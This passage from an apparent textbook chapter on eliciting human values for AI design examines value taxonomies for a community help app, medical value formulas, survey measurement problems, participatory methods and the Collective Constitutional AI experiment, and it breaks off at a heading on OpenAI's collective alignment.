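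When a written answer doesn't show which values lie behind it, the best check is to ask the person who wrote it. Yao and colleagues had their participants state which values took priority in each situation as well as how they would respond, because people can give the same answer for different reasons. For example, two local residents may both want a nursing home reopened, one for her father's sake and the other because she thinks the government has no right to close it. If both just write "open the homes", no classifier can tell their reasons apart.

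## From the name of a value to a definition that can be checked

People asked which value lies behind an opinion often answer with a single word, such as "fairness", which the two uHelp communities understood differently. Suppose Rosa, who is 82, has asked for help on uHelp thirty times and never offered any. As the single mothers understood fairness, the app should stop her from asking again, while as the other community understood it, the app should find her another helper. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, note that people often overlook how different conceptions of an abstract value lead to different design requirements.

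Agreeing on a meaning isn't enough either, because software can only act on conditions it can evaluate from the data it has. Osman and d'Inverno propose recording the words, their meanings and the checkable conditions together, in what they call a value taxonomy.

### Labels, properties and importance

A value taxonomy is a graph, which means a set of nodes joined by arrows. Formally, it has three parts:

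*V* = (*N*, *E*, *I*)

*N* is the set of nodes. Some are labels, which are words for abstract values, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". The others are properties, which are conditions that software can check, such as a member having offered help more often than they asked for it. *E* is the set of arrows, each running from a more general value to a more specific one. *I* gives each node an importance, for example a number from −1 to 1, or marks the importance as undefined.

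The arrows in the taxonomy must never form a loop, so no value can be a narrower version of itself. But a value can have several parents. For example, equal treatment can come under both social justice and equality. This makes the taxonomy a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree.

Properties can appear only at the ends of branches. Osman and d'Inverno argue that it would be paradoxical for a concrete condition to be more general than an abstract value. If properties appeared higher up, a designer would also have to decide whether a property's position should affect its weight when the software scores behaviour.

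Here is uHelp's taxonomy for fairness:

- Fairness
  - Reciprocity
    - Balanced give and take
      - *p*₁: a member's requests are in proportion to their offers of help
      - *p*₂: a member's requests are in proportion to the times others chose them to help
  - Fair treatment
    - Balanced division of labour
      - *p*₃: volunteers share the tasks equally
    - Fitting reward (no property yet)

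Osman and d'Inverno add fitting reward, the idea that more demanding tasks deserve greater reward, to make the example richer. They also imagine how balanced give and take might have acquired two properties. At first the app uses only *p*₂, and it stops some members from asking for help because nobody chooses them, even though they keep volunteering. The developers then add *p*₁, which counts offers.

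### Trying the formulas on invented members

Osman and d'Inverno write the two properties for balanced give and take as follows:

*p*₁: requests / offers > 1

*p*₂: requests / times chosen to help > 1

These inequalities are reversed. Suppose Marta asks for help ten times and offers it twice, while Lena asks twice and offers ten times. Marta's ratio is 5, so she satisfies *p*₁, and Lena's is 0.2, so she fails it. But the mothers wanted to keep out members like Marta, who ask a lot and offer little. The example property in the definition of a taxonomy is also the opposite of *p*₁, with more offers than requests.

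The formula for how well a member satisfies *p*₁ has the same direction as the inequality, so this isn't just a misprint in one line. With *R* for the ratio, the score is (*R* − 1) / (max *R* − 1) if *R* is above 1, and *R* − 1 otherwise. If the designer sets max *R* at 6, Marta scores 0.8 and Lena scores −0.8. The inequality is the same in the published conference version and the longer paper.

The obvious correction, requests / offers ≤ 1 with the sign of the score reversed, gives the top score to a member who never asks for anything and zero to one who gives exactly as much as she takes. That fits a rule against taking too much better than it fits *balanced* give and take. The developers would have to ask the mothers whether a member who only gives is ideal or a sign that something is wrong.

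Another problem is that Rosa has never offered help, so calculating her ratio means dividing by zero. The same is true of every new member, so the app needs to give newcomers some starting allowance so that they can ask for help.

If every request gets exactly one helper, all members can satisfy the corrected *p*₂ only if each helps exactly as often as she asks. This is because the total number of requests equals the total number of times members help, so if one member helps more than she asks, others must ask more than they help. Without some tolerance, the app will therefore nearly always find somebody at fault.

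The formula for *p*₃ does have the right direction. It compares the actual distribution of tasks, *D*, with an equal one, *U*:

*p*₃: difference(*D*, *U*) < *ε*

Suppose four volunteers do 8, 4, 4 and 4 tasks. An equal split would be 5 each, so 3 of the 20 tasks would have to move, a difference of 0.15. The group passes if the tolerance *ε* is 0.2 but fails if it is 0.1. The members may all agree that the work should be evenly divided, but whoever picks *ε* decides whether this split counts as even. The formula also counts lending a chair and covering a night shift as one task each.

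### How important the parent is

Asking people for the importance of every node would be exhausting, so software fills in some of the numbers from the others. For this it needs a rule connecting each parent to its children. Osman and d'Inverno call a taxonomy coherent if every parent's importance is an aggregate of its children's, and they set three conditions on how to aggregate:

- **Symmetry:** the order of the children makes no difference.
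- **Idempotence:** if all the children have the same importance, the parent has it too.
- **Monotonicity:** raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

Monotonicity and idempotence together imply that a parent can't be more important than its most important child or less important than its least important one. If every child is raised to the level of the highest, the parent doesn't fall, by monotonicity, and it now equals the highest child, by idempotence, so it can't have been above that level before. Lowering every child to the level of the lowest proves the other bound in the same way.

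In their example, Osman and d'Inverno use a simple average. If balanced give and take has importance 0.8 and balanced division of labour has 0.6, and both sit directly under fairness, then fairness has importance 0.7. If the community then adds a third, minor aspect of fairness with importance 0.1, the average falls to 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. This doesn't violate monotonicity, which only covers changes in the importance of existing children.

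That result is acceptable if the parent's number only describes how important its parts typically are, but not if anyone uses the number to compare values. Suppose privacy has importance 0.6. Fairness used to rank above it and now ranks below it, although the community has only described fairness in more detail and nobody has come to care less about it. Schwartz also averages items to score his broad values, but all his respondents answer the same items, so extra detail can't lower only one person's scores.

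Other rules avoid some of this, at a price:

| Rule for the parent | Children 0.8 and 0.6 | After adding 0.1 | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.70 | 0.50 | None |
| Fixed weights (0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 after the addition) | 0.70 | 0.64 | Symmetry |
| Each child weighted by its own importance | 0.71 | 0.67 | Monotonicity |
| Highest child | 0.80 | 0.80 | None |

Symmetry means that the order of the children doesn't matter, but it also stops a community from saying that one aspect of fairness is more central than another. That seems a good reason to drop symmetry and use fixed weights, as long as the members choose them. Weighting each child by its own importance is worse than using fixed weights. With children at 0.8 and 0, the parent gets 0.8, but raising the second child to 0.1 lowers the parent to 0.72. Giving the parent the importance of its highest child meets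 all three conditions but ignores everything else the community said.

Averaging also means that zero entries distort the scores unless the software removes them first. The community supporting older people gives *p*₁ and *p*₂ an importance of 0 and *p*₃ an importance of 0.9. Osman and d'Inverno hide the zero branches and describe the remaining nodes as inheriting 0.9. But their procedure calculates importance on the full taxonomy before hiding any branches, which gives reciprocity 0, fair treatment 0.9 and fairness 0.45 instead of 0.9. The score for behaviour has the same problem, because it divides by the number of properties. If volunteers share the work perfectly, this community scores 0.9 with the zero properties removed and 0.3 with them left in.

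When people supply only some of the numbers, Osman and d'Inverno's algorithm calculates the rest. If fairness has 0.7 and one of its two children has 0.8, the other must have 0.6. As written, the algorithm doesn't check that its answers stay on the scale, so if a parent has 0.9 and one of its two children has 0.5, it gives the other 1.3. If all the numbers are present but don't fit together, the algorithm reports an error and stops.

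That error can be more useful than the missing numbers. A member who gives fairness 0.9 and both of its children 0.3 may have been careless, or she may care about some aspect of fairness that nobody has listed, so it makes sense to ask her before changing her numbers.

### When values change

Osman and d'Inverno handle differences between settings by keeping the same nodes and arrows and changing how important each node is. A new meaning goes into the general taxonomy first, where other communities can see it, and a community that has no use for it sets its importance to zero. The single parents could borrow the idea of dividing work evenly in this way. The approach works less well when communities have little in common. Osman and d'Inverno found the values of firefighters in Costa Rica "categorically different" from those in Catalonia, and two such groups might share a taxonomy but use hardly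 any of the same branches.

A community's values also change over time. Van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, observed in *Design for value change* (2018) that value-sensitive design had paid little attention to changes that happen while people adopt and use a technology. He proposed a classification that Osman and d'Inverno summarise as five kinds of change. The sustainability example below comes from van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, and the others come from TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*.

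| Kind of change | Example | In a taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability becomes a core value in energy technology | A new label |
| A value becomes relevant | Evidence from wind turbines in use makes health a concern in their design | Importance rises from zero |
| Priorities shift | Car designers now treat the safety of other road users as equally important | Importance changes |
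| People understand a value differently | Privacy used to be about one's own space and is now mostly about personal data | New labels under the old one |
| People specify a value differently | The EU outlaws battery cages | A new property |

Conceptualisation and specification are easy to confuse. Van de Poel's slides for KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, define conceptualisation as clarifying what a value means in general, and specification as making it specific enough to guide action in a particular context. For example, the EU could specify animal welfare further by banning battery cages, without changing its idea of what animal welfare is.

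The taxonomy can record all five kinds of change but can't detect them. Osman and d'Inverno leave open how the software should obtain new importance figures when the context changes. If the single mothers gradually stopped minding about members who accept help but never give it, uHelp would go on enforcing the old rule until somebody asked the mothers again.

### Defining medical values with doctors

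The work at Hospital del Mar shows that even familiar values are hard to write properties for. It started from the hospital's treatment-intensity scale, which runs from every measure that could prolong life (level 1) to comfort care only (level 5). *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned system that would show doctors which values an action promotes or demotes, and leave the judgement of right and wrong to them.

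Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe a 73-year-old patient with less than six months to live, whom the hospital had admitted at level 4. A doctor inserted a catheter into the patient's abdomen to make the patient more comfortable, though it was not considered useful as treatment. The doctors who recorded the case judged that this promoted autonomy, beneficence, pain control and quality of life, and demoted non-maleficence, justice and cost efficiency. They also thought the patient should have been at level 3. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that the patient's values overlap with the four basic ones. A taxonomy could show this overlap by placing pain control under beneficence.

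The researchers spent several months talking with three doctors to turn judgements like these into formulas. *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) treats beneficence and non-maleficence as depending on consequences, and autonomy and justice on duties.

For the consequence-based values, the doctors chose criteria that describe any patient, such as frailty, discomfort and expected survival. The software compares each criterion before and after treatment. In the simplest version, lower scores are better, and the software subtracts each score after treatment from the score before it, then adds up the results. If discomfort falls from 2 to 0 and frailty rises from 1 to 2, the total is 2 − 1 = 1.

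But the researchers list the same criteria for both values. If both also used this sum, their scores would always be equal and would never show a conflict between them, even when an operation helps in one way and harms in another. Counting only gains towards beneficence and only losses towards non-maleficence would fix this, giving scores of 2 and −1. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report that the discussions produced clear equations for these two values, but they leave the exact functions to a later study.

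The doctors agreed on three norms for autonomy. Staff must tell the patient what having or refusing a treatment would mean, unless the patient prefers not to know. They must respect the patient's wishes about treatment. Nobody may coerce or persuade the patient to accept or reject it. The software can't check these norms itself, so the medical team reports whether it followed each one. Doctors who pressured a patient would therefore have to report themselves.

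The variables also leave out part of what the norms require. They record whether the patient understood the instructions, whether staff informed them about the treatments, and whether the patient decided freely, but not whether staff respected the decision. A patient who understood everything, freely refused an operation and had it anyway would count as a complete success for autonomy.

The researchers found no norms for justice. Judging whether a hospital treated one patient justly requires knowing how it treated similar patients, but the criteria describe one patient at a time.

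Their next step was to ask for judgements about cases instead of definitions. They planned to start from 75 real cases and vary them to make about 150 synthetic ones, concentrating on cases where values might conflict. Ten doctors and nurses would first predict how a treatment would change each patient's criteria. Each would then see 45 cases without the diagnosis and say whether the treatment promoted, demoted or didn't affect each value, so that three people judged every case. Software would search for the formula that best fits their answers, with a penalty for complicated ones:

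*f** = argmax [fit(*f*) − *λ* × complexity(*f*)]

People usually find it easier to judge a case than to define a principle, and other hospitals could repeat the study and compare results. However, the search as described lets a formula use the participant's answer as an input. The best formula would then repeat that answer, so a working version has to exclude it. Even then, thirteen criteria measured before and after treatment give 26 inputs, and many formulas could fit 150 cases about equally well. The formula the search selects may predict the staff's answers without matching their reasons.

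### Whether the property replaces the value

The software may end up promoting a stand-in for the value instead of the value itself. On uHelp, a member can satisfy *p*₁ with little effort by offering help whenever she expects someone else to be chosen. Counting only the times she helped would prevent this, but willing volunteers whom nobody picks would again get no credit, so each property captures only part of balanced give and take.

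*MedConstBench* (2026) tests language models on medical ethics. A panel of models rates each response from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria, three for each of the four principles of medical ethics. One criterion for justice is whether the response considers fair treatment and the just distribution of resources. A response could get full marks on that criterion by discussing fair distribution carefully, yet still recommend something unfair. The overall score weights the four principles equally, so a response that scored 0 for justice and 2 for each of the others would still get 1.5 out of 2.

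Osman and d'Inverno accept that a machine might need only the properties to score behaviour. They keep the labels so that people can see which value each property is supposed to express, argue about whether it does, and replace it if it doesn't. The imagined change from *p*₂ to *p*₁ is an example. Developers with only a list of rules could see that the app had blocked some members, but not that this went against the purpose of the rule.

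This is a good reply, but it depends on people being able to compare the two levels. Osman and d'Inverno expect stakeholders to agree on the abstract values and engineers to write the properties, so the people who know what fairness means to them may never read the formula. The reversed inequality appears in both papers a few lines from a correct description in words, which shows how easily a mismatch can go unnoticed. It also supports the reply, because without that description nobody could tell that the formula was wrong. The best safeguard is probably to show members the app's verdicts on a few invented cases, such as those of Marta, Lena and Rosa, before the app enforces anything.

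Justice at Hospital del Mar is a harder case for the reply. The three doctors who ranked the four values put justice first, yet it's the only value for which the researchers could find no norms. Because the score counts only properties, the value these doctors consider most important would not affect it. Inventing a crude property to fill the gap could be worse, since doctors might take the resulting number seriously. It would be more honest to list justice as "not assessed" beside the other scores, so that doctors know they still have to consider it themselves.

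## Asking people about their values in surveys

The doctors at Hospital del Mar spent several months explaining their values to researchers. A council can't talk to thousands of residents for that long, so it usually sends them a questionnaire. Somebody has usually chosen the list of values before the questionnaire goes out, and the answers mainly help estimate how much weight each person gives each value.

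### What respondents do

In Rokeach's survey, people rank the values within each of two sets of 18. In Schwartz's original survey, they read a list, pick their most and least important values, and rate the rest against those two on a scale from −1 to 7. The scale has more positive than negative points because people in early trials mostly used the upper end.

Both surveys assume that people can say how important something like "equality" is in the abstract. Schwartz's portrait questionnaire avoids this assumption by describing a person, such as a woman who finds it important to have a good time. Respondents rate how much she is like them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and researchers infer their values from the answers. Schwartz (2003) reports in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* that his team simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda,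 Canada and Israel understood every item.

The newest version of Schwartz's questionnaire is longer and more consistent than the one in the European Social Survey, a regular survey of attitudes across Europe. The figures below come from Schwartz's comparison of his questionnaires. Reliability here means how closely answers to items about the same value agree, with a maximum of 1.

| Questionnaire | Items | Minutes | Average reliability for the ten values |
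|---|---|---|---|
| Original rating survey | 57 | 10–20 | 0.61 |
| Portraits, European Social Survey version | 21 | 2–5 | 0.57 |
| Portraits, newest version | 57 | 4–8 | 0.77 |

The World Values Survey mostly asks for opinions, for example on whether divorce is justifiable, and researchers infer broader values from the pattern of answers. In Inglehart's short set of questions, people choose among goals for their country, such as fighting rising prices or protecting freedom of speech. Schwartz objects that such choices are only indirect evidence of personal values. A tolerant person might choose free speech, but so might an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government.

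### Rating and ranking

Ranking forces people to choose, which is useful if a system will have to choose too. But a ranking doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one value to another. A uHelp member who slightly prefers privacy to fairness gives the same ranking as one who would sacrifice almost anything for privacy. A ranking also can't show that someone cares about neither value.

People often rate nearly everything as important when surveys ask them to rate values. Nelson (2026) cites a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens in which over 90% supported several principles. That is good evidence of broad support, but a council can't tell from it what to do when two of those principles conflict.

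Schwartz's solution is to collect ratings and then work out each person's priorities from them. The usual method is centring, which subtracts a person's average rating from each of their ratings:

centred rating = rating − that person's average rating

Suppose Ana rates security 6 and freedom 5, while Ben rates them 3 and 2. Ana's average is 5.5 and Ben's is 2.5, so centring, which subtracts each person's average from their ratings, gives both of them +0.5 for security and −0.5 for freedom. This removes a distortion if Ana just tends to mark high numbers, but it removes a real difference if she cares more than Ben about both values.

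In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) found that, in six samples, one general component accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation in people's scores on the ten values. This component was almost identical to each person's average rating. Some of that variation probably comes from agreement bias, the habit of saying yes to whatever a questionnaire contains.

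The effect is large enough to change how values appear to relate. In a sample of British students, all ten values correlated positively before centring, even those on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Centring makes some negative correlations unavoidable, because each person's centred scores add up to zero. With *n* values that vary equally, the average correlation between them has to be −1/(*n* − 1), or about −0.11 for ten values. A negative correlation between tradition and stimulation after centring therefore doesn't show that people who care about tradition dislike excitement. (The circle itself isn't an artefact of centring, since Borg and Bardi also found it in the raw ratings.)

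Some researchers argue that a person's average rating across all values can be meaningful, because some people are guided by values more than others. Among 54,673 Europeans, this average correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. Agreement bias would also produce these correlations, since someone who marks high numbers for values may do the same for well-being. However, *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values* (Rudnev, 2021) reports a simulation in which centring, or subtracting each person's average from their ratings, gave more accurate value scores under some conditions.

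A designer can keep both the centred and the raw ratings. The centred ratings are better for deciding which value should take priority when values conflict. The designer needs the raw ratings to decide whether members care enough about privacy to want a page of privacy settings, though a high rating might still reflect a habit of giving high ratings.

### Flattering answers and awkward questions

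People may also give answers that make them look good, a tendency called social desirability bias. In the first round of the European Social Survey, 86% of respondents answered the value questions with the interviewer present. The portraits are less direct than the original survey because they don't mention that the topic is values. Yet when Israeli students answered both questionnaires, the average importance ratings for the ten values correlated at 0.95 between them.

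Survey respondents can easily tell that caring for others sounds better than wanting expensive things. If benevolence ranks high and power ranks low, people could be kind or could merely want to seem kind. A private form should help with some of this. uHelp volunteers who defer to an imagined majority at a meeting might give their own views on paper, and the form could include a separate question about what they think the others value.

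Wording affects individual scores more than it affects how a group ranks values overall. When the same students answered both questionnaires, their scores for the same value correlated at between 0.44 (conformity) and 0.70 (stimulation). When Israeli students repeated the portrait questionnaire after two weeks, the correlations were between 0.66 and 0.88, so changing the questionnaire seems to have made more difference than waiting two weeks.

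One likely reason is that many portraits contain two statements. Survey methodologists who reviewed the proposal for the European Social Survey pointed out that a person might want an exciting life but dislike taking risks. If a portrait mentions both, it's unclear which one she should answer. The newest version uses one sentence per portrait.

A small change to a survey question can alter what it measures. Schwartz describes an experiment by Clarke and colleagues (1999), who replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" in Inglehart's questions. More people counted as materialists with the new item when unemployment was high, and with the old item when inflation was high. People's answers reflected the state of the economy as well as their values.

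The order of questions can affect answers too, and designers can limit this by shuffling the items for each respondent.

### When two groups' averages can't be compared

Translation adds another source of error. For Schwartz's questionnaires, one person translates the items and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates them back into English. Schwartz then comments, usually on about half the items, and the process typically takes three rounds. But people can still understand or use a well-translated question differently.

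A simple model of an answer shows why this matters:

answer = *τ* + *λ* × value + error

Here *λ* is how much the answer rises as the person cares more about the value, and *τ* is the starting level. Suppose people in two countries value tradition equally, at 3, and *λ* is 1 in both. They are shown a portrait of someone to whom religious belief is important. In the second country, it is good manners to say that religion matters, so *τ* is 0.5 there and 0 in the first. The average answer is then 3.0 in the first country and 3.5 in the second, the same result a researcher would see if people in the second country valued tradition more.

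With several items for each value, researchers can look for such shifts. If the religious item differs between the countries and the other tradition items don't, the difference probably comes from that item. They check for measurement invariance, meaning that the questions work the same way in each group, at three levels:

- **Configural:** the same items measure each value in every group.
- **Metric:** *λ* is also the same, so researchers can compare how values relate to other things, such as age.
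- **Scalar:** *τ* is the same too, so they can compare averages.

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing values back in*, ran these tests on data from 39,596 people in 20 countries. They could separate only seven of the ten values, partly because the short questionnaire has just two items for most of them. Metric invariance held, but scalar invariance didn't, since requiring equal starting levels reduced a standard measure of fit from 0.91 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The data therefore don't support ranking all 20 countries by, for example, how much they value security.

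Comparing fewer countries can still work. After allowing five items to have different starting levels in Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues could compare the two. Spaniards rated security 0.91 points higher than Danes did on the six-point scale, while Danes rated hedonism 0.40 points higher.

Later studies disagree about which scores can be compared across cultures. *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* applied a looser test, which allows small differences, to data from 274,447 people in 15 countries. Openness to change and self-enhancement passed in almost every round of the survey. But a 2026 review, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, concludes that openness to change is the only one of Schwartz's four broad groups whose averages are not comparable. It also advises against comparing cultures' average scores on the main moral foundations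 questionnaire.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* covers 374,565 people surveyed between 2002 and 2024. Of the 35 countries that repeatedly took part, only 17 reached metric invariance over time. In the others, scores may have changed partly because people came to understand the questions differently.

A comparison can pass these tests and still be unfair. If people in one country rate all the tradition items half a point higher out of habit, the result looks just like a real difference in how much they value tradition.

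The same problem can arise between communities that share a country and a language. Both uHelp communities could give "fairness" an average rating of 6 out of 7, even though they mean different things by the word.

### Surveys about the values AI should follow

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate, from 1 to 7, how important four features were to them when choosing AI services. The last two columns below show each feature's average rating minus the country's average across all four features, which gives the same result as centring each respondent's ratings and then averaging.

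| Feature | US | Germany | US, centred | Germany, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 | +0.58 | +0.24 |
| Measures against harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 | +0.21 | +0.39 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 | −0.89 | −0.47 |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch emphasise that Americans gave higher ratings throughout, although the difference for encouraging positive values disappeared once they allowed for AI use, politics and other characteristics. Germans rated safety lower than Americans did, but the centred figures show that Germans gave it more priority over the other features. Four items are too few to separate a habit of marking high numbers from real enthusiasm for all four features, so neither the raw nor the centred ratings can establish which country cares more about safety.

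The samples may also have included too many AI users. The respondents came from commercial online panels, with quotas to match the population on traits such as age and sex. Only 10.8% of the Americans said they never used AI, yet in a representative survey five months later, only 33% of American adults said they had used a chatbot. The questions differed, since "AI-supported applications" covers far more than chatbots, but the gap is large. People who used AI more also rated all four features higher, so if the panels contained too many AI users, the averages are probably too high.

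Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, surveyed 51,993 Americans online in late 2025 about their attitudes to AI. A simple random sample of that size would give percentages with a margin of error under half a point. But any bias in who answers online surveys would be just as large with 52,000 people as with 1,000.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a much smaller survey of attitudes to AI, with 1,330 adults from a randomly recruited panel. Weighting the answers to match the population made them less precise. The design effect, which measures this loss of precision, was 1.68, so the sample was about as informative as a simple random sample of 792 people (1,330 / 1.68). The resulting margin of error is about 3.5 points, which is more meaningful than a smaller margin from a survey of volunteers because the panel was recruited at random.

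Both of these surveys focus on attitudes to AI rather than the values people want it to follow. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (elandgre, Barnes and Hobbhahn, 2023), an earlier survey of 1,000 Americans, came closer by asking whose values should guide AI assistants, government advisers and robots. The researchers rewrote the descriptions until people could answer questions that checked their understanding. According to *Aligned with who*, a summary of the results, they concluded that the current default way of choosing an AI system's values leads to the option people liked least.

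Open questions yield different information from ratings. In the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people across 75 countries described in their own words what they want from AI. Of these, 49% asked for truthfulness, the only value that more than a quarter mentioned. Some of them wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to give unpopular views. A high average rating for "accurate and reliable results" would conceal that disagreement. But people who don't mention safety may still consider it essential, so the share who mention a value doesn't measure its importance.

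### A fixed list and no particular situation

Most value surveys limit respondents to a list of values the researchers chose, so asking more people doesn't add any values to the list. An open question at the end helps a little, but by then people have spent several minutes thinking in the survey's terms.

The lack of a specific situation in Schwartz's questions is harder to judge, because it's partly deliberate. Schwartz wants to measure what people care about across their whole lives, and the experiment with prices and jobs shows how easily current events affect answers to more specific questions. A designer has less reason to avoid that influence. If a hospital's community worries more about privacy after a data leak, the designer needs to know, even if the community's basic values haven't changed. *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment* (2024) places its questions about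 values in four settings: collaborative writing, education, public services and healthcare. Answers about one setting are more useful for designing a system there, but less informative about other settings.

Only a survey can estimate how common a value is in a large population, which is the best reply to the critics. Suppose 3 of 12 people at a workshop mention landscape. Even if the organisers chose them at random, the true share among residents could plausibly be from about 5% to 57%. If 300 of 1,200 randomly chosen residents call landscape essential, the range is about 23% to 27%. But the survey can produce that figure only if someone thought to put landscape on the list. It therefore makes sense to ask a small random sample open questions first, build the list from their answers, and then send the list to a larger sample.

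In a community of 40, designers can survey everyone, so the main risk is that some people don't reply. If 25 members answer and rate privacy 6 on average, while the other 15 would have rated it 2, the true average is 4.5. Sending reminders to those 15 would help more than any correction to the ratings of the 25.

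## Workshops, consultations and other participatory methods

In participatory methods, the people affected by an AI system do more than answer a fixed questionnaire. They help write the list of values, explain what its entries mean to them, or choose between values when the system can't satisfy them all. Some methods take a handful of people three hours, and others involve tens of thousands of people online.

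### Value sensitive design

The information scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed value sensitive design since the 1990s. It combines three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the system will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In the empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys and observation to find out what those people think and do. In the technical investigation, they examine how particular features support or hinder those values. Designers go back and forth between the three because an interview can reveal a value nobody considered at the start.

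Value sensitive design distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use the system, from indirect stakeholders, whom it affects even though they don't use it. In *The Watcher and the Watched* (2006), Friedman and colleagues studied a camera that showed a public plaza live on a screen in a nearby office. The office workers were direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza were indirect ones. The researchers surveyed 750 people in the plaza and interviewed 120 in a second study, and found that more women than men were concerned about the camera. A designer who consulted only the office workers would probably have missed the concerns of people in the plaza.

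One technique is the value scenario, a short story about a technology that many people have used for years. Ordinary design scenarios tend to feature a satisfied user, whereas value scenarios also cover indirect stakeholders and harm. A value scenario for uHelp might describe a neighbourhood where almost everyone has arranged help through the app for ten years. A widower without a smartphone notices that nobody knocks on his door any more, because his neighbours, though as kind as ever, now wait for requests. The scenario brings up a harm to a non-user that a meeting of current members might never have considered.

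Another technique, value dams and flows, helps designers decide which features to include. A value dam is a feature that designers should leave out because even a few stakeholders strongly oppose it. A value flow is a feature that many stakeholders want. Suppose uHelp's developers propose a public record of who has helped whom. Of 40 members, 35 like the idea and 5 strongly object, because the record would show how often they have needed help. A majority vote would approve the record, but it would be blocked if the developers treated strong opposition from 10% of members as a dam. This protects people who have a lot to lose, but it gives a small group a veto, and the developers choose the threshold.

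The engineering association IEEE turned similar ideas into a standard process for companies, IEEE 7000, which it published in 2021. Its steps for eliciting values are roughly these:

1. The project team describes how and where people will use the system, and identifies direct and indirect stakeholders.
2. The team and stakeholders ask what benefits and harms the system could bring, how it could affect its users' character, and what duties it could help them fulfil or lead them to neglect. These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. The team also considers the ethical traditions of the cultures where people will use the system.
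3. They group the answers under core values and note what each core value involves in this setting.
4. They rank the core values, and the company's management commits itself to the ranking.
5. They record the results in a value register and derive design requirements from it.

The question about character is useful because people rarely raise the subject themselves. uHelp's members, for example, might complain about unfair requests without considering whether counting favours could make them more calculating. Management's role is more worrying because a ranking that managers have to approve may reflect the company's priorities.

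### Choosing within real limits

Workshop participants can endorse every value presented to them. Participatory Value Evaluation makes this harder by giving people a set of policy options, with the expected effects of each, and asking them to choose a package that stays within a limit such as a budget.

Suppose a government can accept 50 points of extra pressure on hospitals. Letting visitors into nursing homes adds 20 points, reopening hairdressers adds 15 and reopening bars adds 30. A participant can choose the nursing homes with either of the others, but all three would add 65. If she chooses the nursing homes and hairdressers, she leaves 15 points unused, perhaps because she wants to keep the pressure on hospitals lower.

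Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021), in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, describe the Dutch consultation on lockdown rules that supplied the Covid opinions for Axies. The researchers used the choices of about 30,000 participants to estimate how they weighed the effects of each option. Participants gave preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 the same weight as preventing 168 deaths among people over 70. They also disliked lifting restrictions only for particular groups, writing that they wanted decisions that would unite people.

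Asking participants how important "equality" is could not have produced the figure of 168. But no participant stated that figure, and many might reject it if they saw it. The organisers also chose the options and the limit, so someone who thought the government should hire more nurses could write that down but not select it as an option.

### Writing a language model's constitution

Anthropic trains its models partly with a constitution, a set of written principles that a model uses to judge possible responses. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether the public could write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the experiment.

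The participants were 1,002 American adults, selected to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates and statements they considered nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

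Software then sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, that tended to vote alike. It scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score among the selected statements was 0.723. If support is equal in both groups, a statement needs about 85% in each to reach that score.

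*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the scoring protects some minorities. Huang and colleagues put 708 people in one group and 386 in the other. (They don't explain why these add up to more than 1,002.) If everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller group agreed with a statement, it would have 82% support overall but score only 0.5, so it would fail.

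A minority spread across both groups gets much less protection. If the five uHelp members who objected to the public record were split evenly between the groups, each group's agreement rate would be 87.5%. The score would be 0.77, and the proposal would pass.

The public's constitution shared about half of its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about equally well on language and maths. It matched the opinions of every American political group slightly less well, probably because it declined to answer more often.

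Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. The models' harm scores differed slightly, but Huang and colleagues label the score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model did better.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the public's contribution, because some of the difference between the models could come from repetition. The researchers removed repeated ideas from the public's constitution but left them in Anthropic's, where the word "harmless" appears six times. They also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

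*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the experiment showed this way of writing a constitution to be technically feasible. The research also led Anthropic to add a principle about respect for disability rights to its own constitution, according to the model card for Claude 3 (2024).

### OpenAI's collective alignment

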